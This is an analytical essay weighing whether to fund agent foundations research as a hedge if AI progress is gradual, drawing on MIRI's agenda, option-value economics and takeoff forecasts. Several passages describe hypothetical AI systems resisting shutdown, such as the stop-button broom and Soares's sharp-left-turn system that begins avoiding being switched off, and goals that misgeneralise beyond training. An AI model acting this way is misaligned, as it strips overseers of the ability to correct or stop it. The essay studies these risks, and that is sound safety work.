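# Should agent foundations research be funded as a hedge if AI progress is gradual?

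## What is agent foundations, and why would gradual progress weaken the case for it?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how reasoning, decision-making and goals work in general. Its researchers hope to make advanced AI understandable enough to align, so that it reliably pursues what its makers intend. They study idealised reasoners and prove theorems about them, and seldom train or test AI models. Most of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which published its first research agenda in 2014.

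Much of the case for agent foundations research rested on a worry that AI would become powerful suddenly, leaving no chance to learn from mistakes. If AI improves gradually, engineers could possibly find and fix safety problems by trial and error, and the theory looks less necessary. Some funders and researchers still want to fund it as a hedge. Whether they should do so depends first on what the theory is and what its supporters expected it to do.

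### The four research topics

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called the core of MIRI's programme "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A highly reliable agent would keep behaving as its programmers intended even in situations they did not foresee. The paper divided the problem of designing such agents into four topics.

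One problem in agent foundations is how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and forecasts what it will observe next. That predictor is outside the environment it observes, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is modelling, so the only candidate worlds are those that contain it. Nobody had a good definition of that set of worlds, or of simplicity within it.

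Decision theory is another topic in agent foundations. The standard advice is to work out what would happen after each available action and take the one with the best outcome. But a deterministic program will take only one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Suppose such a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the program treats the copy's move as fixed, it betrays, and so does the copy. Both do worse than they could have by cooperating, even though they were bound to make the same choice.

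Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things the reasoner already knows, when it has not had time to work out the answer. The remaining topic, "Vingean reflection", is reasoning about more powerful successors. An AI system that designs a smarter one cannot check everything its successor will do, because a successor whose every move it could foresee would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, most naturally that the successor reasons in a similar way and that this way of reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this, because it shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

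### Logical uncertainty and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 to illustrate the problem. Someone who has not done the calculation has no reason to favour any digit, so a sensible degree of belief in the claim is about 10%.

Ordinary probability theory rules that answer out, by the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The claim must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain. If the digit is anything else, the same rule makes the claim's probability zero. The only possible answers are therefore 0% and 100%, and the reasoner cannot tell which is right without doing the calculation she skipped. An AI system is often in the same position when it tries to predict the results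 of a plan or a piece of software.

Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial solution that treats beliefs as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a belief of 10%. A slow process produces proofs day by day, and the reasoner has to set good prices before the proofs arrive. Its prices pass the test if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in "polynomial time") could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. If a reasoner kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit is a 7" as n grew, a trader could sell every such share, pay out on roughly one in ten, and make an average of 20 cents a share indefinitely. To pass the test, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

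Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that passes, and proved that many other desirable properties follow from passing the test. They acknowledged that the algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so it guarantees nothing about the 87,653rd digit by any given date. It also uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. They called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

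MIRI meant such results to clear up confusion, never to serve as blueprints. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called this aim "deconfusion", getting to the point where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. At twenty he could think about infinity coherently, not because he was a better mathematician than they were, but because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had developed since. MIRI hoped to give future AI developers equally clear concepts for words like "optimization" and "aiming" before anyone tried to solve the engineering problem with them.

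### The original case

*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk that MIRI's executive director gave at Google, sets out the argument that developers would need those concepts in advance.

The argument begins with the possibility that nobody will be able to correct the first very capable system. Engineers can send software updates to a space probe only while its antenna, its receiver and the code that applies the updates all work. An AI system may also resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on. The talk illustrates this with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, using a program that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. If pressing a stop button would leave the cauldron empty, a sufficiently capable broom has a reason to stop anyone pressing it. One repair is to add a bonus for being suspended,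 set so that the broom expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. MIRI's researchers found that this makes the broom act as if the chance of a press were zero. The broom then doesn't interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to refuse an update that deletes the button from its code.

The designers may not understand what they are building. MIRI's test of understanding is whether someone could write the program if they had unlimited computing power. Someone could do this for chess, by having the program search every line of play to its end and work backwards. MIRI's director admitted that he could not write a program, for any computer, that would put a strawberry on a plate with no catastrophic side effects. Powerful systems can appear even when nobody has this kind of understanding. Natural selection produced human brains with no model of what it was doing. It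 favored reproduction, but people ended up valuing love and good food for their own sake, and using birth control. Training a neural network to score well on some measure might likewise produce a system whose goals match the measure in training but differ from it elsewhere.

Finally, a small mistake in a powerful system can be fatal. Rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash because they operate under stresses that turn minor defects into disasters. Strong search processes also find odd cases that designers overlooked. Soares and Fallenstein cited a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillator but instead used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the seemingly relevant features would never have revealed this solution. They concluded that even extensive testing would not be enough, and that developers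 also needed a formal account of why a system should behave well. They accepted that work begun so early might prove irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was the larger risk.

These premises depend on one another. People who only partly understand a machine can still make it safe if they survive its failures and can improve the next version, and much engineering has always worked this way. So the argument needs a reason to think that this cycle of failure and improvement will stop working. MIRI gave one when it listed "large and rapid capability gains" among the four propositions behind its case. A jump large enough to make experience with earlier systems a poor guide is called a discontinuity. Gradual progress puts this part of the argument in doubt.

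### How the theory was supposed to help

Someone who accepts the whole case might still wonder how theorems about ideal reasoners would affect a working AI system. MIRI's supporters gave different answers and did not always make clear which one they meant. Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the answers into four groups in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*.

| Argument | What the theory would provide | How mature it would have to be |
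|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight into particular failures, such as those that come from flawed decision procedures | Partial results are enough |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, which help developers to foresee, notice and fix problems | No exact or finished theory needed |
| Precise specification | A way to build at least one advanced system from the ground up and know how it reasons | Exact enough to build from |
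| Prediction | Rough forecasts of how any given agent will act | Exact enough to cover systems that owe nothing to the theory |

Precise specification requires a theory that works for at least one system, so developers can choose whatever method of building it suits the theory. Prediction requires a theory that works for any system somebody has already built, including neural networks that nobody can interpret. John Wentworth, a researcher who is aiming for a theory of this second kind, compares it to statistical mechanics, without which physicists could in practice predict little of interest, even though they could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics.

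The objections weaken some arguments for agent foundations more than others. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of rationality to stay inexact, useful near the case that inspired them but too loose to support further layers of theory or engineering. If he is right, agent foundations can't provide precise specification or prediction. The argument from deconfusion is weaker too, since several steps separate a clearer idea of agency from a safe product. Other critics accept that an exact theory may exist but doubt that anyone could use it. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, a later definition of an ideal agent based on it, are already exact, but a reviewer at the funder Open Philanthropy pointed out in 2017 that they seem to have had little application to real AI systems. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has argued that work on machine learning also clears up confusion.

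Incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend because its claim is so modest, though Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly for fear of speeding up AI. The other three, as Rice and Manheim present them, are arguments that HRAD is indispensable and should come before everything else. To justify HRAD as a hedge, a funder needs a claim somewhere in between, that the theory has a fair chance of mattering a great deal in some futures. Supporters who insist that there is no hope without the theory are making a different claim, so refuting them does not refute the case for a hedge.

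### Gradual takeoff and prosaic alignment

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI having a small influence in the world to having an overwhelming one. The research group AI Impacts describes two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier written several agent foundations papers, used economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition includes four years in which output grows by an average of about 19% a year.

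Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, and that version would already transform the world. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about his dispute with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

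"Gradual" describes his idea better than "slow", because progress may still be fast. In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes very powerful through many small steps, and weaker systems give warning of what stronger ones will do. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one beside it. It discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

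Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning "prosaic" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence built with today's kind of machine learning and without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. Christiano urged his colleagues in 2016 to take the prospect of such AGI seriously. Some at MIRI thought prosaic alignment was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had strong enough evidence to say so, and that researchers could start at once with the techniques they already had. Because "prosaic" describes the method and not the pace, prosaic AGI could still arrive in a sudden jump from a bigger neural network, and gradual progress could still end in a design that nobody has thought of yet.

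So far, events have favoured Christiano on both counts. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 judges in *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, that takeoff has been much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted, and that AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence.

### Why both favour experiments

If progress is gradual, developers get more than one try. They can rely on iterative methods (building a system, watching how it fails and correcting it), mostly while failures are still survivable. This makes a proof worked out in advance less valuable. If progress is also prosaic, experiments on present-day networks provide evidence about something close to the systems that will eventually matter. Precise specification loses the most value, because a recipe for building a different kind of agent is of little use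 when every leading developer is training neural networks. Deconfusion and prediction lose less, since neither requires developers to change their approach.

Competition is another reason gradual progress would weaken the case for agent foundations. When AI is profitable at every stage, more companies have time to start developing it, and each will weigh the cost of safety. They might all accept a method that adds 1% to the cost of training, but would be much less likely to accept one that needs a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of tests. Researchers who know the existing systems well are better placed to find cheap methods.

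Still, trial and error could fail in a gradual takeoff. Programmers can watch a program misbehave and have no idea how to fix it. Success depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with how long alignment takes to solve, and nobody knows either. A hundred years would probably be enough. Ten might be enough if the problem has a cheap and intuitive solution that somebody finds almost immediately. Otherwise time would run short, because developers, standards bodies and governments would still have to agree to use the solution once it was found, which could take years more. Davidson estimates that takeoff will last less than five years.

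The early debate largely missed another use for theory. *What just happened?* suggests that MIRI and Christiano both valued an understanding of intelligence mainly for building aligned AI from scratch. Developers might instead build a neural network without that understanding and then use the theory to align it. It concedes Christiano's forecasts but remains enthusiastic about agent foundations because of this possibility. The idea is attractive but demanding, because the theory would have to describe systems that nobody designed with it in mind, which comes close to what Rice and Manheim call prediction. A funder therefore has to decide whether a theory with such uncertain prospects deserves money even if most progress in AI safety continues to come from experiments.

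## How does the option argument work, and what would make the option worthless?

An option is a right to do something later without any duty to do it. A call option, for example, lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price within a set period. She buys if the market price rises above the fixed price, and otherwise loses only what she paid for the option. Some supporters of agent foundations research defend it in the same way. They argue that employing a few theorists costs little, and that the funder loses only their salaries if iterative methods keep AI safe, but developers have another approach to turn to if those methods fail.

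Economists call the worth of this freedom "option value." It can come from delaying an irreversible decision, which would be a reason for a funder to keep her money, or from spending a small sum to learn something, which would be a reason to pay some theorists now.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), argued that uncertainty about environmental damage is, in certain important cases, a reason to restrict the activity that causes it. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both results concern choices that can't be undone.

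The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that a government could keep or turn into farmland. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. It will find out if it waits one period. Clearing the forest at that point would give a total benefit of 140, while keeping it would give 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. At even odds, committing now to keep the forest forever would be worth 190 on average. Waiting would be worth 230 on average, because the government could keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise.

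An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare clearing the forest now with keeping it forever. If the government can wait, clearing now must also be better than waiting, which is a harder test to pass. But the government gains from waiting only if it has a real prospect of learning something in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD's example is climate change, where delaying action avoids sunk costs but lets warming continue.

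Estimates of how much the value of waiting matters vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued a year's delay to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

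Delay can be valuable even to someone who learns nothing from it. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* distinguishes between the value of postponement alone and the value of new information. A research funder might gain from postponement alone if better tools made the same work cheaper a few years later.

In AI, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies first to developers. Releasing a powerful system that nobody can recall is irreversible, so there is a case for delaying the release until people understand the system better, but that is not a reason to fund theorists. A funder who considered only the value of waiting would keep her money until she could see whether iterative methods were failing.

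### The value of a small early stake

Waiting helps only when the information arrives by itself. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), by the economist Robert Pindyck, gives two small examples that show how much this matters.

In one example, a company can start a project for $1. There is a 50% chance that this finishes the job. Otherwise, finishing takes another $4. The finished project pays $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so the project seems to lose 20 cents. But the company can walk away if it would need to spend the extra $4. It then spends $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an average gain of 40 cents. It should start at once, because it can only find out how hard the work is by doing it.

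In the other example, the project costs $3 today and pays $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average. Here the company should wait, because the cost will change whether or not it builds anything.

Researchers can find out whether there are useful theorems about trained neural networks only by trying to prove some. But the speed of takeoff, and how well iterative methods cope with it, will become clear whether or not anyone funds agent foundations research. A funder who takes both points seriously would pay for some exploration now and keep most of her money until she knew more.

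Companies often treat research this way. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, imagined a drug company that can spend $15 million on research and then decide whether to build a plant. The plant will cost $40 million, $80 million or $120 million, each equally likely, and the drug will bring in $90 million on average. The average profit before research costs is therefore $10 million, too little to justify the $15 million. But if the research reveals what the plant will cost, the company will build only in the two cheaper cases, and its average profit before research costs will rise to $20 million. The extra $10 million comes entirely from avoiding a one-in-three chance of losing $30 million.

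Even after doing the research early, the company may be better off waiting to build. Suppose the plant will cost $80 million and revenue is equally likely to be $130 million or $50 million. Building immediately earns $10 million on average. Waiting to learn the size of the market, and building only if it is large, earns an average of $25 million. Even if a rival took $20 million of sales in the meantime, waiting would still earn $15 million on average.

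Dixit and Pindyck used the same reasoning to explain why many copper producers kept loss-making mines open in the mid-1980s. Closing them would have scattered workers with specialised skills, and it would have been expensive to rebuild the business after prices recovered. A small research field could face a similar problem. If its members leave for other jobs, a funder who later wants a theory of agency may find no one to fund.

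### What has to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and which work will help. A researcher might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

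Other work is more valuable when done early, such as changing a movement's direction or acquiring a lasting skill. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested that one early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought most early research on specific dangers was worthwhile mainly for these indirect reasons, because it could show whether a risk was credible or give the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers.

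Ord's remaining reason to start early was "serial depth". In some research each result depends on the one before, so a hundred people hired at the last moment cannot do in one year what ten people would have done in ten. This reason fits agent foundations best, since the aim there is often to find concepts that someone else can later use to state the problem. Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay, and the business examples he knew of suggested that a head start of at most a couple of years would be enough.

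Ord later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for early research as a hedge. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, the number of people working on it is growing, and each extra hour of work achieves less than the one before. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each hour of their work will have counted for more. This favours research that produces useful results quickly. A theory that needs a long chain of results would be least ready if the danger came early, which is the case Cotton-Barratt had in mind, so his argument supports agent foundations less than it appears to.

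When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. At the end of 2026, those dates are 14 and 24 years away. Researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones that worried Ord, so nearsightedness is a smaller problem than it was, but they also have less time to complete any long chain of results. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that plans should allow for this uncertainty. A funder who gives some weight to late dates still has a reason to begin slow work now.

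### A formula for the hedge

The value of the hedge is easier to discuss when its parts are separate:

V = p × u × m × d

- **p** is the chance that iterative methods fail badly enough for theory to be needed.
- **u** is the chance that developers would then use a mature theory in time. This is what "exercise" means here.
- **m** is the amount by which the funding raises the chance that a mature theory exists by then.
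- **d** is how far the theory would reduce the probability of catastrophe in such a future, if developers used it.

With the invented values p = 0.2, u = 0.25, m = 0.05 and d = 0.4, V is 0.001, so the funding lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If u is only 0.05, the reduction falls to 0.02 percentage points. Advocates of theory seldom discuss u, but a fivefold disagreement about it changes V as much as a fivefold disagreement about the probability that the theory will succeed.

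Doubling u, the chance that developers will use a theory, is worth as much as doubling m, so a funder could also spend money on raising u. That may be cheaper if the obstacle is that nobody has turned a theorem into something an engineer can try.

The factors are easy to misjudge because they are conditional on one another. A sudden jump in capability is one way iterative methods could fail, but it would also leave developers almost no time to change course. An estimate of u based on a year with ordinary deadlines would be wrong for that scenario.

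The dependence can also raise the value of the hedge. Suppose half of the futures in which iterative methods fail include a long pause in AI development. In those futures u is 0.45 and m is 0.09, because theorists have time to finish and developers have time to adopt what they find. In the other half u is 0.05 and m is 0.01. The averages are still 0.25 and 0.05, but V is now about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.1, and nearly all of it comes from the futures with a pause. These numbers are invented too, but anyone who expects theory to matter mainly after a pause should say so, because the case for funding then depends heavily on how likely a pause is.

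The formula leaves some things out. Theory might be useful even if iterative methods work, through the incidental insights that Rice and Manheim describe. It might also do harm, as Wei Dai worried about decision theory. And V helps a funder only if she compares it with what the same money would do elsewhere.

### A pilot with the right to stop

An option is worth more than an immediate commitment because its holder can stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot project in agent foundations costs 1 and scaling it up costs another 10. The pilot shows whether the theory applies to real AI systems. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case the scaled-up programme is worth 50.

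| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages at once | 0.1 × 50 − 11 | −6 |
| Run the pilot and scale up only if it succeeds | 0.1 × (50 − 10) − 1 | +3 |
| Run the pilot, but scaling up comes too late four times in five | 0.1 × (0.2 × 50 − 10) − 1 | −1 |
| Run the pilot, but scale up after half of all failures as well | 0.1 × 40 − 0.45 × 10 − 1 | −1.5 |

Staging turns a bad investment into a good one because the funder avoids spending 10 in the nine cases out of ten where the theory is no use. This advantage disappears if scaling up usually comes too late. A one-in-five chance of 50 is worth 10, which is what scaling up costs, so even a successful pilot gains the funder nothing and she has lost the 1 she spent on it. If she could tell in advance whether there was still time, and scaled up only when there was, she would still lose 0.2 on average. Without that foresight,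 and with these numbers, the programme has to arrive in time at least two times in five for the pilot to break even.

The bottom row of the table shows a different failure, in which the funder cannot bring herself to stop. The management scholars Adner and Levinthal (2004) warned in *What Is Not a Real Option* that companies often mistake a series of small payments for an option. Small payments limit losses only if someone ends them when the news is bad. In the invented example, a funder who continues after more than a third of failed pilots would do better not to start.

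Adner and Levinthal thought stopping was hard because of the "impossibility of proving failure", which has little to do with weak will. The owner of a share option can look up its price, cannot change the share's value by her own efforts, and knows when the option expires. A research project has no market price and usually no expiry date. If it misses a target, that shows only that these people did not reach it with this much time and money. They might still succeed with more, or the work might have another use. The people running a project tend to find new reasons to continue, and the people paying for it may have no good way to answer them.

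Agent foundations is unusually exposed to this problem. The algorithm for logical induction is impractical, but a successor might not be. Deconfusion is even harder to declare a failure, because a concept that is muddled this year may become clear next year. Adner and Levinthal propose deciding in advance which results would end the project, and by when. They admitted that strict rules can end a project that has failed at its original aim but turned up something valuable by accident. Theorists could fairly reply that much of the best theory has come from such accidents. But a funder who accepts that reply without limit no longer has an option, because she has made an open-ended commitment, paid for in instalments.

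### Kidd's grant and Lucassen's objection

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the AI safety training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. PIBBSS supports more than agent foundations. Kidd praised Martín Soto's work there on decision theory, but also Adam Shai's on interpreting AI models and Gabriel Weil's on making AI companies legally liable for harm.

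Kidd's reasoning was close to an option argument. He thought that PIBBSS mainly supported "blue sky" research, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if things went worse than he expected. For example, "alignment MVPs", AI systems just good enough to do alignment research, might not work, or there might be a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. He also thought such research might prove useful if AGI took longer to arrive than he expected. It was neglected because large funders had moved towards applied work.

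He gave the smallest sum the project would accept, so that other donors had time to consider it, and said he might give much more later, which resembles a pilot. But he thought his money made less difference than it would have at a smaller project, because PIBBSS already had a large budget. In the formula, that means a low m. He also worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability research, and admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. This last point is serious by Adner and Levinthal's standard, because a donor who cannot tell whether a pilot has succeeded has to rely on someone else to tell her when to stop.

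James Lucassen, another researcher, doubted that this research was an option at all. He said that all the prominent approaches to alignment rely heavily on a slow takeoff, because it would make the problem much easier, and that researchers had mostly given up trying to find out which kind of takeoff to expect. So even if agent foundations produced good results, he suspected that "we just blast ahead with methods that are many times easier". Those methods would probably be enough if takeoff was slow, but if it was fast, everyone would die with the theory unused. In the formula, u would be close to zero in the futures where p mattered.

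Lucassen saw two possible ways to avoid this problem. Researchers might find evidence of a fast takeoff that was early and convincing enough to make leading developers pause or drop their plans. Or agent foundations might produce a method so good that developers would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. He thought both were unlikely, but added that extra work on them could still be valuable.

Kidd replied that the speed of takeoff was not his main concern, and he was unsure what research would help most if takeoff was fast. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two other situations. In one, progress towards AGI stalls for a long time and researchers have time to design highly reliable agents. In the other, developers build AI systems that can do alignment research, governments or companies impose a moratorium on superintelligence, and the AI systems work on the rest of the alignment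 problem in the meantime. Existing theory would then give the AI systems something to build on and help the people supervising them to judge their output.

Lucassen agreed that theory would be more useful in these situations than in the one he had been picturing. But he thought people should work on what could help soon, and begin work that takes a long time to produce results only if a moratorium suddenly gave everyone more time. He found the argument about supervising AI researchers the most persuasive case for agent foundations he knew of. Its strength depended on how much of the remaining work needed new concepts, and on how quickly people would lose the ability to check concepts more advanced than their own. He didn't know either answer and hesitated to bet on the argument.

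His advice to hold off is another version of the argument that waiting has value. It is right about anything money can buy quickly, but weaker for things that take years to produce whatever the budget. A moratorium might last only a year or two, and a field with no experienced theorists would spend much of that time training some. That supports keeping a small group at work now, but not a large programme, because the group could expand after the moratorium began.

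Lucassen's original objection is strongest if takeoff is sudden, because developers would have neither warning nor time. It is weaker if takeoff is gradual and developers can see that iterative methods aren't producing a lasting fix for their systems' misbehavior. They would then have a reason to look for another approach. So the hedge may be worth most in this kind of gradual takeoff, though agent foundations was first meant for a different future.

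### Would developers slow down or switch?

Kidd's moratorium requires developers to stop, or someone to stop them. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going until the others agree to stop too. Such an agreement carries a legal risk, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

A law binding every company would avoid this problem, but a government would have to see the danger in time to pass it, and companies in other countries could carry on. Lucassen's first way out, early and convincing evidence of a fast takeoff, would therefore have to persuade governments as well as developers.

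If no halt came, developers would have to adopt the theory while their systems kept improving. If progress became twice as fast and adoption took two years, the systems would improve as much in that time as they previously would have in four years.

But developers can change their methods without halting, so u also depends heavily on what changes the theory would require. If it gave them a better test for dangerous goals, or a modest change to training, they could use it without slowing down, and the invented figure of 0.25 would not be absurd. If they had to abandon neural networks and build a different kind of agent, 0.05 seems too high unless a government imposed a long halt. A funder who wants a hedge that someone might use should therefore prefer theory that applies to the systems developers already build.

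## In which futures would theory help where experiments could not?

Agent foundations research is useful as a hedge only if iterative methods fail in a way that theory could fix. They could fail because AI jumps in capability after years of gradual progress. They could also fail while progress stays gradual, if the worst flaws stay hidden until systems are powerful or have already done irreversible damage. Or developers could switch to a new kind of AI, to which the lessons of today's language models do not apply.

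### A jump after years of gradual progress

One of the dangers Kidd mentioned was a "sharp left turn", a phrase of Nate Soares's. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team would eventually train an AI system whose abilities extended far beyond its training. The system would master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly, and at the same moment its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow.

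Soares expects this because he thinks abilities generalise further than goals do. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because these lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies to counting any sort of object. A system that has learned part of this structure tends to learn the rest. Nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended, since good reasoning is compatible with almost any goal. In a passage quoted in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief. A system gets no such correction for a goal that fits every training case but differs from the intended one elsewhere.

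To show why early success might mislead, Soares imagined a company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to follow objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to leave Minecraft's landscape intact. They also give good answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable and begins to avoid being shut down. Its improved reasoning carries over to the new situation, but its trained willingness to be switched off does not. Every earlier experiment was reassuring, so more experiments of the same kind would not have helped.

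Developers in that position would need a way to keep a system's goals fixed while its abilities changed, or to correct the goals afterwards. MIRI's work on Vingean reflection, which concerns how a reasoner can trust a more powerful successor, addresses part of this problem. Theory might also show whether such a turn is likely. Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he could not say in advance which ones. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because most of the early evidence he expected had already arrived, and people who were still sceptical would probably remain so until it was too late. A funder who waits for better evidence about this danger may therefore not get it in time.

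Quintin Pope, a critic discussed in the review, thinks the human case is a poor guide to AI. Humans advanced far beyond other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so he sees no reason to expect a second leap of the same kind. The review replies that progress also requires people to recognise which ideas make sense and build on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. An AI system that could do the same in every field might go far beyond human knowledge.

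The review, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, said that public models could not yet do this to any significant degree. AI systems have since taken on a large share of AI research, which depends on judging ideas and building on them. They seem to be acquiring the ability gradually, with people still involved, which makes a sudden turn somewhat less likely than it looked then.

Another reply accepts that AI will become much more capable than people but doubts that its motives must then change. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) uses its author as an example. He has understood since his teens that evolution gave him his drives because they helped his ancestors to reproduce, but he has never wanted to be rid of them, and he is happily married with a child. That is encouraging. Yet he has never become a sperm donor, which would have served evolution's "aim" far better. He cares only weakly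 about the result his drives evolved to produce, as Soares would predict. For AI, a great deal depends on whether developers can instil drives that they would be content to see survive.

Evidence on jumps in ability is easier to find. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concluded that large jumps are rare. Grace and colleagues had earlier searched the history of technology and found several advances that each matched more than a century of previous progress on some measure, but too few to make one likely in AI. Owen found that he could predict a model's average score on a broad set of tests to within 20 percentage points from models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Single skills sometimes appear abruptly, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more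 than 90% correct in one step, and those steps involved roughly ten times as much computing power or more.

These findings make the leap in ability that Soares predicted less likely, but they do not measure whether good behaviour keeps up with ability, which is the other half of his prediction. Shah and colleagues also advised caution as long as no theory rules out jumps.

### Why faster progress is not a jump

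METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating the recent acceleration of progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A small team studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

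The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. According to Lorica, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

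If the estimate is right, researchers at Anthropic must be doing far more than twice as much work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. Researchers improve only the efficiency, so to double the overall pace they must improve it perhaps two to three times as fast as before. They also need computing power for experiments. If their own work and the experiments matter equally, and only the work increases, progress grows with the square root of the work. The researchers must then be doing between four (2²) and nine (3²) times as much. Cotra raised this to about ten because discoveries get harder once the easiest have been made. Anthropic's staff had informally put the figure at about twelve.

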